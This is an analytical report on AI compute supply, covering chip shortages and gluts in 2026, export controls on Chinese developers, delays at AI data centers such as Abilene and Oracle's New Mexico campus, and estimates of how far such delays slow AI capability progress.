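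Beyond that, chip factories become the limit. An owner upgrading a factory waits 12 to 18 months for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, then installs it and adjusts the process until enough of the chips work. Building a new factory in the United States takes about two and a half to three years, and permits and other preparation can add more time.

Orders this large are also too big relative to the market to be bought off the shelf. Epoch AI thinks $300 billion of compute could mean tens or hundreds of millions of chips. JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A cluster of 100,000 chips is 0.6% of the 2026 total and a cluster of a million is 6%, but an order for 25 million would exceed the estimate for all of 2027.

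The dollar thresholds are rough. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips in a Microsoft cluster, so a developer with the right partner can rent far more than a few thousand chips. But the leading developers are well past the size at which they could expand without construction. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI needed at least another $18 billion of compute within a year, which is in the range of what very large data centers and power plants cost.

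### Shortage and surplus in 2026

The lead times for renting and buying apply only when sellers have chips, which they often did not in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on chips at cloud providers, as demand for Anthropic's models soared and newly funded AI companies looked for compute. H100 rents rose by about 40%. By June, providers had no chips of any type left to rent on demand, and a buyer of just 1,000 had to wait 12 to 15 months, according to a brokerage report summarised in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. A cloud provider can normally fill an order of that size within days, but during the shortage buying the chips took as long as building a data center.

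Developers had to ration their compute. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz blamed the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel some products (Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). These are problems with serving customers, but training uses much the same chips, so a developer that runs short has to choose between serving its current customers and training its next model. Google's choices about who got its chips may have contributed to the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

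The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply by the end of November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet capacity they had committed to rent. Parekh cites an index, based on actual deals, that shows rents for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, down 24% since mid-October. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

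Chips were still expensive to rent. Rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, were 9% below their peak but 48% higher than in late August. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that over the year as a whole, rental prices rose while developers had to charge their own customers less. The discounts also helped large training runs less than other work. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk said that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is not a neutral source on SpaceX's prices, but his claim fits how training works, since only a tightly connected cluster can do a flagship run efficiently.

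Even so, a developer with enough money could get a large amount of compute without building anything. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Renting all of them for 90 days would cost about $540 million and provide enough compute for a run near the lower end of the estimates for GPT-4.5. In late 2026, then, a developer could more or less buy the compute for a run of that size off the shelf, but not for one as large as Astra's.

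Renters pay much more for the right to leave early. In October, contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, while five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Short-term tenants thus paid two to four times as much per month. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, puts the cost of building a megawatt at $50 million, so 15 months of short-term rent would have covered construction. Renting at these prices is reasonable for a few months while a data center is late, but very expensive as a long-term substitute for owning one.

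Some tenants also risk losing their chips during a training run. After an initial period, either side can end SpaceX's large leases on 90 days' notice, half the time Astra's pretraining took. A developer that lost its cluster could resume from a checkpoint, but only after finding another cluster.

### Aurora

Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, shows the risk of planning around processors that do not exist yet. Intel won the contract in 2015 and promised a 180-petaflop machine (180 million billion operations a second) for 2018, using its future Knights Hill processor. Intel ran late with the processor and then cancelled it, according to The Next Platform (2023), and Argonne had to accept a new design.

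| Date of plan | Planned speed | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 180 petaflops | 2018 |
| 2018 | over 1,000 petaflops | 2021 |
| 2021 | over 1,000 petaflops | 2022 |

The redesigned machine also depended on processors that Intel had yet to make. Intel confirmed 2021 as the target, but in July 2020 it announced that its new manufacturing process had problems and that the graphics processor for Aurora would be at least a year late. Data Center Dynamics reported that the US Department of Energy then confirmed that Aurora would be late too. In April 2021 a fact sheet from Argonne's computing facility, ALCF (2021), gave 2022 as the delivery date. Crews were still installing the machine in 2023.

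Measured from 2015, a project planned for three years had taken eight by then, a slip of about 167%. That is close to ITER's slip since its founding treaty. Part of the extra time went into a much better computer, more than five times as fast as the original design. Measured from the 2018 redesign, the slip was about 67%, almost the same as the average for nuclear plants. Most of the delay came from the processors, not from pouring concrete or connecting power. Some of the processors' features were custom-made. Intel spent a year developing one component of the graphics processor at the department's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer*.

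While it waited, Argonne bought Polaris, a machine built with processors from Nvidia and its rival AMD. It was delivered and installed in August 2021, and researchers were due to start using it early the next year, according to FOX Business' *Department of Energy, Hewlett Packard Enterprises unveil Polaris supercomputer*. Argonne could therefore get a computer quickly if it accepted chips already for sale. Polaris was much smaller than the machine Argonne was waiting for, so it was a stopgap rather than a replacement.

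AI developers usually have a similar alternative. If Nvidia's next chip is late, they can keep training on the current one, as they often do anyway. Aurora's design, by contrast, depended on one supplier's future products. Developers take on some of the same risk when they design their own chips, as OpenAI has done with Jalapeño.

### Developers under export controls

The US government restricts sales of the standard product to Chinese developers, so many of them have rented Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 they began to lose that option. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already making cloud companies abroad keep 51% of their capacity for customers outside China, and that black-market prices for a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Chinese companies rushed to secure capacity before the United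 States acted (*Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, International Business Times, 2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the export controls (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Within two weeks, sellers of Nvidia chips were reportedly refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

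The best-known delay to a model predates these rules. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had put off a model planned for that May, mainly because it could not complete a training run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. The export controls were at most an indirect cause, since Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and slow data preparation also contributed. The case still shows that even a very capable developer cannot readily replace the standard chip with a different one. Software and methods that work on one may fail on the other, and staff have to find out why before the run can succeed.

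### Taking over someone else's chips

A developer that rents an existing cluster avoids the wait for construction, but unless the chips were idle, somebody else has to stop using them. Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which SpaceX had built for its own Grok models, for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from renting compute to those two companies, while Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. The loss to SpaceX was probably smaller than the size of the site suggests, because it had struggled to make Colossus 1 work with its other data centers.

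The export rule moves chips in a similar way. Parekh expects the rule to leave more capacity for American developers, because suppliers can redirect chips that would have served Chinese companies in Southeast Asia. The Americans would gain compute without waiting for new construction, and the Chinese companies would lose about as much.

The unsold servers of November 2026 are an exception, because a new tenant can use them without displacing anyone. But such a surplus can disappear quickly. Five months earlier, nothing was left to rent on demand, and a developer that needs 100,000 well-connected chips on a fixed date cannot count on finding them idle.

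One developer can avoid construction delays by outbidding another, but they cannot all do so at once. If every developer tried to double its compute next month, most would fail no matter how much they paid, because next month's supply depends on chips already in production and buildings started a year or more ago.

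## How late AI data centers run

AI developers that cannot rent enough chips depend on new data centers, so they need to know how reliable announced opening dates are. Nobody has compiled a record of data center delays comparable to those for dams and reactors. Several 2026 surveys estimate that between a quarter and a half of sites are late, but one research firm thinks these surveys are badly wrong. Outsiders have also tracked a few sites almost month by month.

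### Identical halls, one power supply

A large data center has halls of chip racks, equipment that powers them, and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that remove the heat. Much of this repeats from hall to hall and building to building. The first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. It has eight buildings, each with room for about 50,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Standard designs, factory-built power units and precast concrete help the largest sites go up as fast as mid-sized ones, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on satellite images of 138 American projects.

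In 2025, Meta cleared one site in late April, had the first structures up eight weeks later, and installed chips in weatherproof fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still unfinished. This was the fastest project in SynMax's data. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's, so the tents probably explain the speed better than anything about the company.

The power supply is much less repeatable, because it depends on the local grid, regulators and often the neighbours. A grid connection now takes seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use, are made in factories, but a single part can delay them. Suppliers quote three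 to five years for one kind of bushing, an insulated fitting that carries current through the transformer's casing.

Builders can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but they need turbines, fuel and an air quality permit. Customers who ordered jet-engine-based turbines in 2025 will receive them between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Construction executives also report a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. The Abilene site alone had 7,000 workers a day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

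Experienced builders plan around these waits. They order transformers and switchgear long before construction starts, hold land in several places, and quietly buy from Chinese manufacturers. Some pay 10% to 15% in advance for a place in the queue for on-site generators. This helps companies with the cash but leaves everyone else further back in the queue.

### How long a gigawatt takes

The largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis. Epoch AI expected the site to pass a gigawatt three months later.

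Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so the range leaves out everything before that. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. If nobody has announced that a building is working, Epoch AI assumes it starts working 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates power from the number and size of the chillers. This method could be off by a factor of two in either direction, although it was almost exactly right in the two cases where the true cooling capacity was known.

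The 122 days that xAI took to build the first Colossus are a poor guide to how quickly anyone can build a gigawatt data center. The company fitted out an existing warehouse instead of putting up a building. The site also started with about 100,000 chips, which had a fourteenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 in 2026.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach a gigawatt of total power. The next table compares those forecasts with the power available to the chips in late 2026, as listed in Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power available to the chips, because cooling and other equipment also need electricity.

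| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Chip power, late 2026 | Implied total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.35 GW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.62 GW |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | under 676 MW | under 0.88 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.88 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.07 GW |

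Two of the five still seem to be short of a gigawatt at least five months after the forecast date, although Epoch AI had called Fayetteville borderline from the start. These errors show that even a careful outside observer with satellite images and permits, forecasting only months ahead, tends to expect data centers too early. They do not show that Microsoft or Meta missed a date of its own.

### The surveys

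The most quoted survey comes from Sightline Climate, a data company. The company found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late and expected delays at 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026, according to Latitude Media. Companies had planned at least 16 gigawatts of capacity worldwide for 2026, but only 5 were under construction early in the year. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

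Two other groups reached similar figures in April 2026. SynMax told the Financial Times that about 40% of American sites due in 2026 were at risk of delay and that major projects would probably be more than three months late. A white paper by Oxford University's Smith School and the financial services company Marex found that 35% to 50% of planned AI data centers were behind schedule (Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026)). Stephen Lezak, who co-wrote the paper, dismissed much of the announced capacity as boasting.

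Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that such figures reflect announcements more than construction. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites developers build and lease out.

### How the denominator produces the disagreement

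The share of AI data centers that miss their opening date depends on whether the count includes announced sites that are not under construction. Suppose companies have announced 100 sites for 2026. Forty have no permit, power supply or customer, and none of them opens. The other 60 are under construction, and six finish late. The late share is then 46% if all announced sites are counted and 10% if only those under construction are.

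Developers often announce several data centers at once and pursue whichever gets permits and power first, so an abandoned site may never have been a serious plan. According to SynMax, nearly 600 American projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, were at one point due to open in 2026. By April, about 200 projects totaling 10 gigawatts still looked likely to. That month, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly for data centers, although the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts.

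Estimates can also exaggerate a delay by treating a whole campus as due when only its first part is. A developer called Cloudburst planned to open 50 megawatts of a 1,200-megawatt campus in Texas in 2026. Some public estimates listed all 1,200 for that year, which overstates the capacity at risk 24-fold. A Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, may be another example. Tom's Hardware reported that the whole campus was due in late 2026. SynMax's images from early April showed construction on only one of its plots, which would suggest a long delay if that report was right. Epoch AI took late 2026 to be the handover date for the first building only, with the rest following by the end of 2028.

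Sightline also seems to miss a good deal of real construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say their own satellite analysis shows that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SynMax estimates that the United States added about 11 gigawatts in 2025, nearly twice what Sightline counted for the whole world. If Sightline tracks mainly large, well-publicised projects, its sample probably contains too many ambitious newcomers and too few routine expansions.

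However, SemiAnalysis' forecast could have moved by only 1% even if half of all builders missed their announced dates. An analyst who already expected a site to open six months late has no reason to revise the forecast when it does, and bad news about one site can cancel out good news about another.

Unlike the construction record, none of the surveys measures delay from the final investment decision. That baseline would exclude speculative announcements but compare every financed project with its owner's estimate. Sightline's 26% for 2025 comes closest, because it is based on what happened rather than what an analyst expects. QTS, an established developer that publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024, all due online by the end of 2025. About a quarter of that capacity was still under construction after the deadline. A late share of about a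 quarter therefore looks plausible even for serious projects, though neither figure shows how long the delays were.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. SemiAnalysis sells its data center forecasts to investors and technology companies, and advertises them throughout its rebuttal. SynMax sells the tracking service behind its figures, and Sightline is in a similar business. Marex, which funds the Oxford research, serves traders in metals and energy, and the prices of both depend on how much gets built. The companies whose sites are in question have the most obvious interest, and OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all told the Financial Times that their Texas sites were on schedule.

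### Evidence from late 2026

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that, by June, builders had started on only half of the American data center capacity due in 2026 (ServerNews, *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*, 2026). Given typical build times, very little of the other half can open before 2027. In September, Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online in the next two years (Martucci, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, 2026). Both banks' figures are shares of announced plans, so SemiAnalysis' objection applies to them as well.

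In October the Korean news site iNews24, citing the Financial Times, reported that at least 47 large American projects had been late, withdrawn or unable to get approval in 2026. The figure comes without a total number of projects, and it combines delays with cancellations. According to a Bloomberg column quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), almost half of the American pipeline belongs to first-time developers, so further delays are likely. Established companies have had trouble too. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

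Despite these delays, data center construction in the main American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity was vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. An industry can build more every year and still miss many of its deadlines, for the same reason that SpaceX could be both fast and late.

### New Jersey

DataOne, a developer that had never built a data center in the United States, began a campus in New Jersey in 2025 for the cloud company Nebius. It planned to deliver the first 50-megawatt phase in four months with precast materials and factory-built sections.

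| Date | What DataOne had promised or delivered |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Promises 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | Moves the first delivery to August |
| September 2025 | Says the 50 MW building is almost ready, but has chillers for only half of it |
| October 2025 | Delivers the first 25 MW |
| December 2025 | Is still installing the other chillers |
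| January or February 2026 | Completes the 50 MW |

The first phase took 10 to 11 months, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who reconstructed the dates from company statements and satellite images. That is 150% to 175% longer than the four-month plan, almost as large an overrun as ITER's since its founding treaty. The March targets allowed six months for the full 50 megawatts, which makes the overrun about 65% to 85%.

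DataOne's main mistake was promising to finish the building in four months. It was six or seven months late, but still quick by industry standards. Prefabrication worked well for the shell, which is the easiest part to prefabricate and went up very fast. But late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing and testing the power, cooling and plumbing took much longer than expected.

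### Denton

Core Scientific, another fairly new builder of AI data centers, told investors in late 2024 that it would start handing over sites, including one in Denton, Texas, to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of June 2025. A quarter later, it planned to add 70 megawatts in Denton and reported permit problems. It also had to redesign some equipment because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 chips. It now promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts across its sites by the end of 2025.

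By mid-2025 the company was blaming weather and construction problems for the delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed. Satellite images from October 29 showed several buildings at Denton without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that Core Scientific would miss the year-end target.

Denton's delay can't be calculated properly, because the first date was for starting the handover and the later one was for finishing it. The causes of the delay are more informative. Permits, storms and faulty equipment are familiar problems in building power stations, and an experienced builder would have allowed time for them. The chip redesign is a newer problem. Construction takes long enough for Nvidia to release new chips, so the tenant's requirements can change before the building is ready.

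### New Mexico

Oracle's Project Jupiter is a campus of four buildings in southern New Mexico that will run AI systems for OpenAI. It needs about 2.5 gigawatts of power, which the developers planned to generate on site from natural gas.

The developers split the gas turbines into two power plants. New Mexico applies stricter rules to a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 tons for one plant and 249.97 for the other, but state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

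Oracle gave up on the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and nobody had built the pipeline. In March and again in July, the state land commissioner refused to let it cross state land. Federal regulators opened a full review in May and asked for routes that avoided state land, but the pipeline company said none were workable. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the company moved the pipeline's opening from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

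| Source of the date | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' original public schedule | Start of operation | End of 2026 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Completion of the campus | End of 2028 |
| Oracle, June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | First power | 2029 |

In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause about events outside a party's control. According to Wheatley (2026), *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, the notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the site missed its target date, now given as 2028. Oracle also said that the project "remains on our planned schedule". That could be true of a 2028 date for the whole campus, but it is hard to reconcile with a delivery in early 2027.

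The news since then has mostly favoured SemiAnalysis' estimate. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that in October Oracle was considering bringing gas by truck. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day and a tanker of liquefied gas holds a little under one million, so matching the pipeline's full capacity would take more than 400 deliveries a day. Trucks could plausibly supply part of one building, which might bring the first power sooner without helping the rest of the campus much.

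Later that month the developers were still waiting for the air permit and had not started building the power plant (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In November they joined the state in asking to delay the permit hearing, the first time they had wanted to slow the process down. By then there were finished buildings on the campus without power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

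### Abilene

Abilene is a useful contrast because the customer and the type of building are much the same. Its developer, Crusoe, started work in June 2024 and expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025. It began the other six in March 2025 and expected to finish them in mid-2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. The first two began operating in September 2025, roughly three months late.

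Progress on the rest was hard to judge from outside. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene was running at 0.6 gigawatts, about half of the campus. By April 23 it had corrected the estimate to half that, or only about two working buildings. The site then grew quickly. An entry for November 1 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raises the figure for Abilene's computing power from the equivalent of 764,000 H100s to 1,019,000, which matches an increase from six working buildings to eight.

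If both estimates are right, Crusoe brought six buildings into operation in little more than six months. But it had started building all six at around the same time, so each took well over a year. The last ones were at most about four months late, because Epoch AI may have recorded them some weeks after they began operating, and Crusoe may have meant only that construction would be finished by mid-2026.

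### How far this resembles the construction record

| Site and milestone | Planned | Actual or estimated | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 12 months | 15 months | 25% |
| Abilene, other six buildings | 16 months | up to 20 months | up to 25% |
| New Jersey, first 50 MW | 4 months | 10–11 months | 150–175% |
| New Mexico, first power | 12 months | at least 38 months | over 200% |

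The New Mexico row counts from November 2025 and assumes that SemiAnalysis is right about 2029. Knuhtsen and colleagues picked New Jersey and New Mexico as examples of delay, so these sites are not a fair sample. Still, their delays cover much the same range as those in the construction record. Abilene's delay is close to that of a typical public IT project, and the delays at the other two sites are far above the 64% average for nuclear plants.

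The New Mexico campus is the most like a dam or a reactor project. The whole campus depends on one pipeline that officials can refuse to permit, and neighbours have opposed the project at every step. Using standard buildings did not prevent the delay. The developers also started construction before they had secured either the gas or the permit to use it, whereas a more cautious owner would have settled both before committing the money.

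DataOne's four months and Core Scientific's first dates also look optimistic, like the unrealistic schedules that Flyvbjerg describes. Builders should set more realistic schedules as they gain experience, but newcomers keep joining the industry. The record for power at one site is also doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so even an experienced builder is often attempting something bigger than it has built before.

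Delays affect AI data centers differently than reactors, partly because a company can use the first buildings before the last ones are finished. OpenAI was using the first two buildings at Abilene for more than a year before the last ones were ready, whereas ITER's owners can't run the reactor with only seven of its nine modules. A company with land in several places can also drop a site that runs into trouble, at least until it has put up the buildings. OpenAI once intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

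It is still unknown whether data centers have a fat tail of extreme delays. SynMax found that the median build had become five months faster, but it left extreme delays out of that calculation. Sites like the one in New Mexico may be rare, or too little time may have passed for many data centers to become very late.

Until someone collects better data, it makes sense to forecast the buildings and their power supply separately. For a site like Abilene, with power available and an experienced builder, adding about a quarter to the schedule is a reasonable start. For a site still waiting for a pipeline or a grid connection, the buildings hardly affect the opening date, so it makes more sense to base the forecast on the record of similar energy projects, including the time spent getting permits.

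## How far a late data center slows AI progress

Pass-through is the share of a delay in compute that becomes a delay in model capability. If a data center opens six months late and its owner's models reach each level of capability three months later than they otherwise would have, the pass-through is 50%.

A developer can limit how much a late data center slows it in several ways. If it planned to open the site some time before it needed the chips, the first months of delay don't slow its work. OpenAI may have benefited from this with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The site may have been Abilene, where the first two buildings had room for about that many chips and opened in September 2025, roughly three months late. Thompson estimates that training began around January 2026, after the buildings had opened. The delay would still have slowed OpenAI if it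 would have started training sooner with the chips in place.

The developer can also rent a cluster, or train on chips that it had been using to serve customers. Outsiders seldom know how many chips it could move this way, although Anthropic has started to report its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Better training methods help too, and researchers can keep improving them while the building is unfinished.

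### A six-month delay in numbers

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If all the new compute arrives six months late, the developer's plan called for 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times as much compute as it has. At the combined rate of progress, it makes up a factor of 2.2 in

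ln 2.2 ÷ ln 15 = 0.30 years

or about 3.6 months. The pass-through is therefore about 60%. More generally, if compute grows by a factor *c* each year and methods by a factor *m*,

pass-through = ln *c* ÷ (ln *c* + ln *m*)

The developer can reduce the loss further by renting chips and by moving some of its own from serving customers to training. Suppose it has 100 units of compute for training and had expected 224 by now. If it rents 30 units and moves 40, it has 170, and the planned amount is only 1.3 times that. The loss falls to 1.2 months and the pass-through to 20%.

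Recent estimates of the growth rates give a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. The next table combines this figure for methods with each of three measures of compute.

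| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Progress lost to a six-month delay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 3.4 months | 56% |
| Capacity of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 2.9 months | 49% |
| OpenAI's total stock, 2025 | 2.2-fold | 2.3 months | 39% |

The first row applies to a developer that cannot train a larger model until the site opens, and the last to one that is adding the site to a large existing stock. The estimate for methods is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Across that range, the loss in the first row would fall from 4.2 months to 1.8 months.

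The formula also assumes that a developer can use compute in any quantity. A flagship model that needs all of a new cluster has to wait the full six months, so the pass-through for that model is 100%. The program's best model may still improve in the meantime, as OpenAI's did when it trained GPT-4o further during the wait for GPT-5.

### When research needs the same chips

The calculation so far assumes that methods improve at the same rate whether or not the data center opens on time. But researchers have to test their ideas, and larger tests need more chips. If a late data center also delays experiments, better methods will arrive late too.

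Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which this effect is as strong as it can be. They use a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. Their first equation makes the time horizon *Y* depend on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of methods *A*:

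*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how quickly methods improve, given the compute *E* that researchers have for experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. After an adjustment that Whitfill and colleagues expect to take months, methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. All progress then depends on compute, so if every chip arrives six months late, capability eventually falls six months behind.

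Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% if staff numbers kept growing as before, compared with 50% in the simple version. Compute therefore accounts for about 90% of progress, and a six-month delay would set progress back by 5.4 months.

They checked part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. Models with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship held fairly well across four orders of magnitude of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the first equation. Because methods barely varied within each family, it cannot test the second, which raises the pass-through from about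 half to nearly all. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons somewhat and more investment in methods making up part of the loss.

A six-month delay to all of a developer's new compute probably sets back its progress by two to six months, depending mostly on how much its researchers need that compute. A delay to one site among several has a smaller effect.

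### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

A single delay sets AI progress back by at most the length of the delay, however many years pass afterwards. A lasting fall in the growth of compute sets it back more, because compute falls further behind its earlier trend every year. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such a fall was likely even if every builder kept to its schedule.

Rented chips have almost no lead time, while a new chip factory takes four or five years. Epoch AI summarises this as about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's stock of compute, worth a little over $15 billion, kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay that until around 2035.

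A delay of one year per tenfold increase is too short to produce that date. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, or 5.3 years. Adding a year for each tenfold increase brings the total to 7.1 years, which gives 2032.

Epoch AI gets the remaining three years by assuming that investors will fund one step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and only then fund the next. Each step is then delayed by all the lead time added since 2025, including what earlier steps added. If a step is one year's growth of 2.2-fold, it adds about four months to the lead time. The first step therefore takes about 4 months longer than it would have in 2025, the second 8, the third 12, the fourth 16 and the fifth 21. Together they add just over five years. Epoch AI says only that the delays "accumulate", but adding them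 up this way reproduces its forecast.

| What investors do | Extra time | A trillion dollars of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Order earlier to allow for longer lead times | none | around 2030 |
| Order on the old timetable, without waiting for results | 1.8 years | around 2032 |
| Wait for results at every step | about 5 years | around 2035 |

A long lead time therefore slows growth much less if investors order the next data center before they know whether the last one was a good investment. They may not, because an investor that orders a trillion dollars of equipment and misjudges demand could lose most of that money.

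Epoch AI acknowledges that the slowdown could be smaller. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before customers do, owners can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could push projects through, and automation might speed up construction. Epoch AI also suggests that a tenfold increase might add only four months of lead time "instead of 8 months", but its best guess elsewhere in the same essay is a year. In the reconstruction above, eight months of added lead time would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 3.4 years and four months by about 1.7, so the size of the slowdown depends heavily on a number Epoch AI is unsure of.

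Investors do not seem to have waited much so far. Epoch AI found that spending on AI data centers, chips and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In August, it judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. But it had also calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would soon exceed their operating cash flow. After that, the companies depend more on outside investors, who may be less willing to fund early orders.

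### What slower growth would cost

Growth in training compute need not slow as soon as growth in the total stock of chips does, because a developer can use a larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another year or two. If the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, the share for training has to rise 2.3-fold a year. A developer that starts with 10% of its research compute in final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, would need 23% after one year, 52% after two and more than 100% after three. The share left for experiments would shrink throughout, which could slow the improvement of methods.

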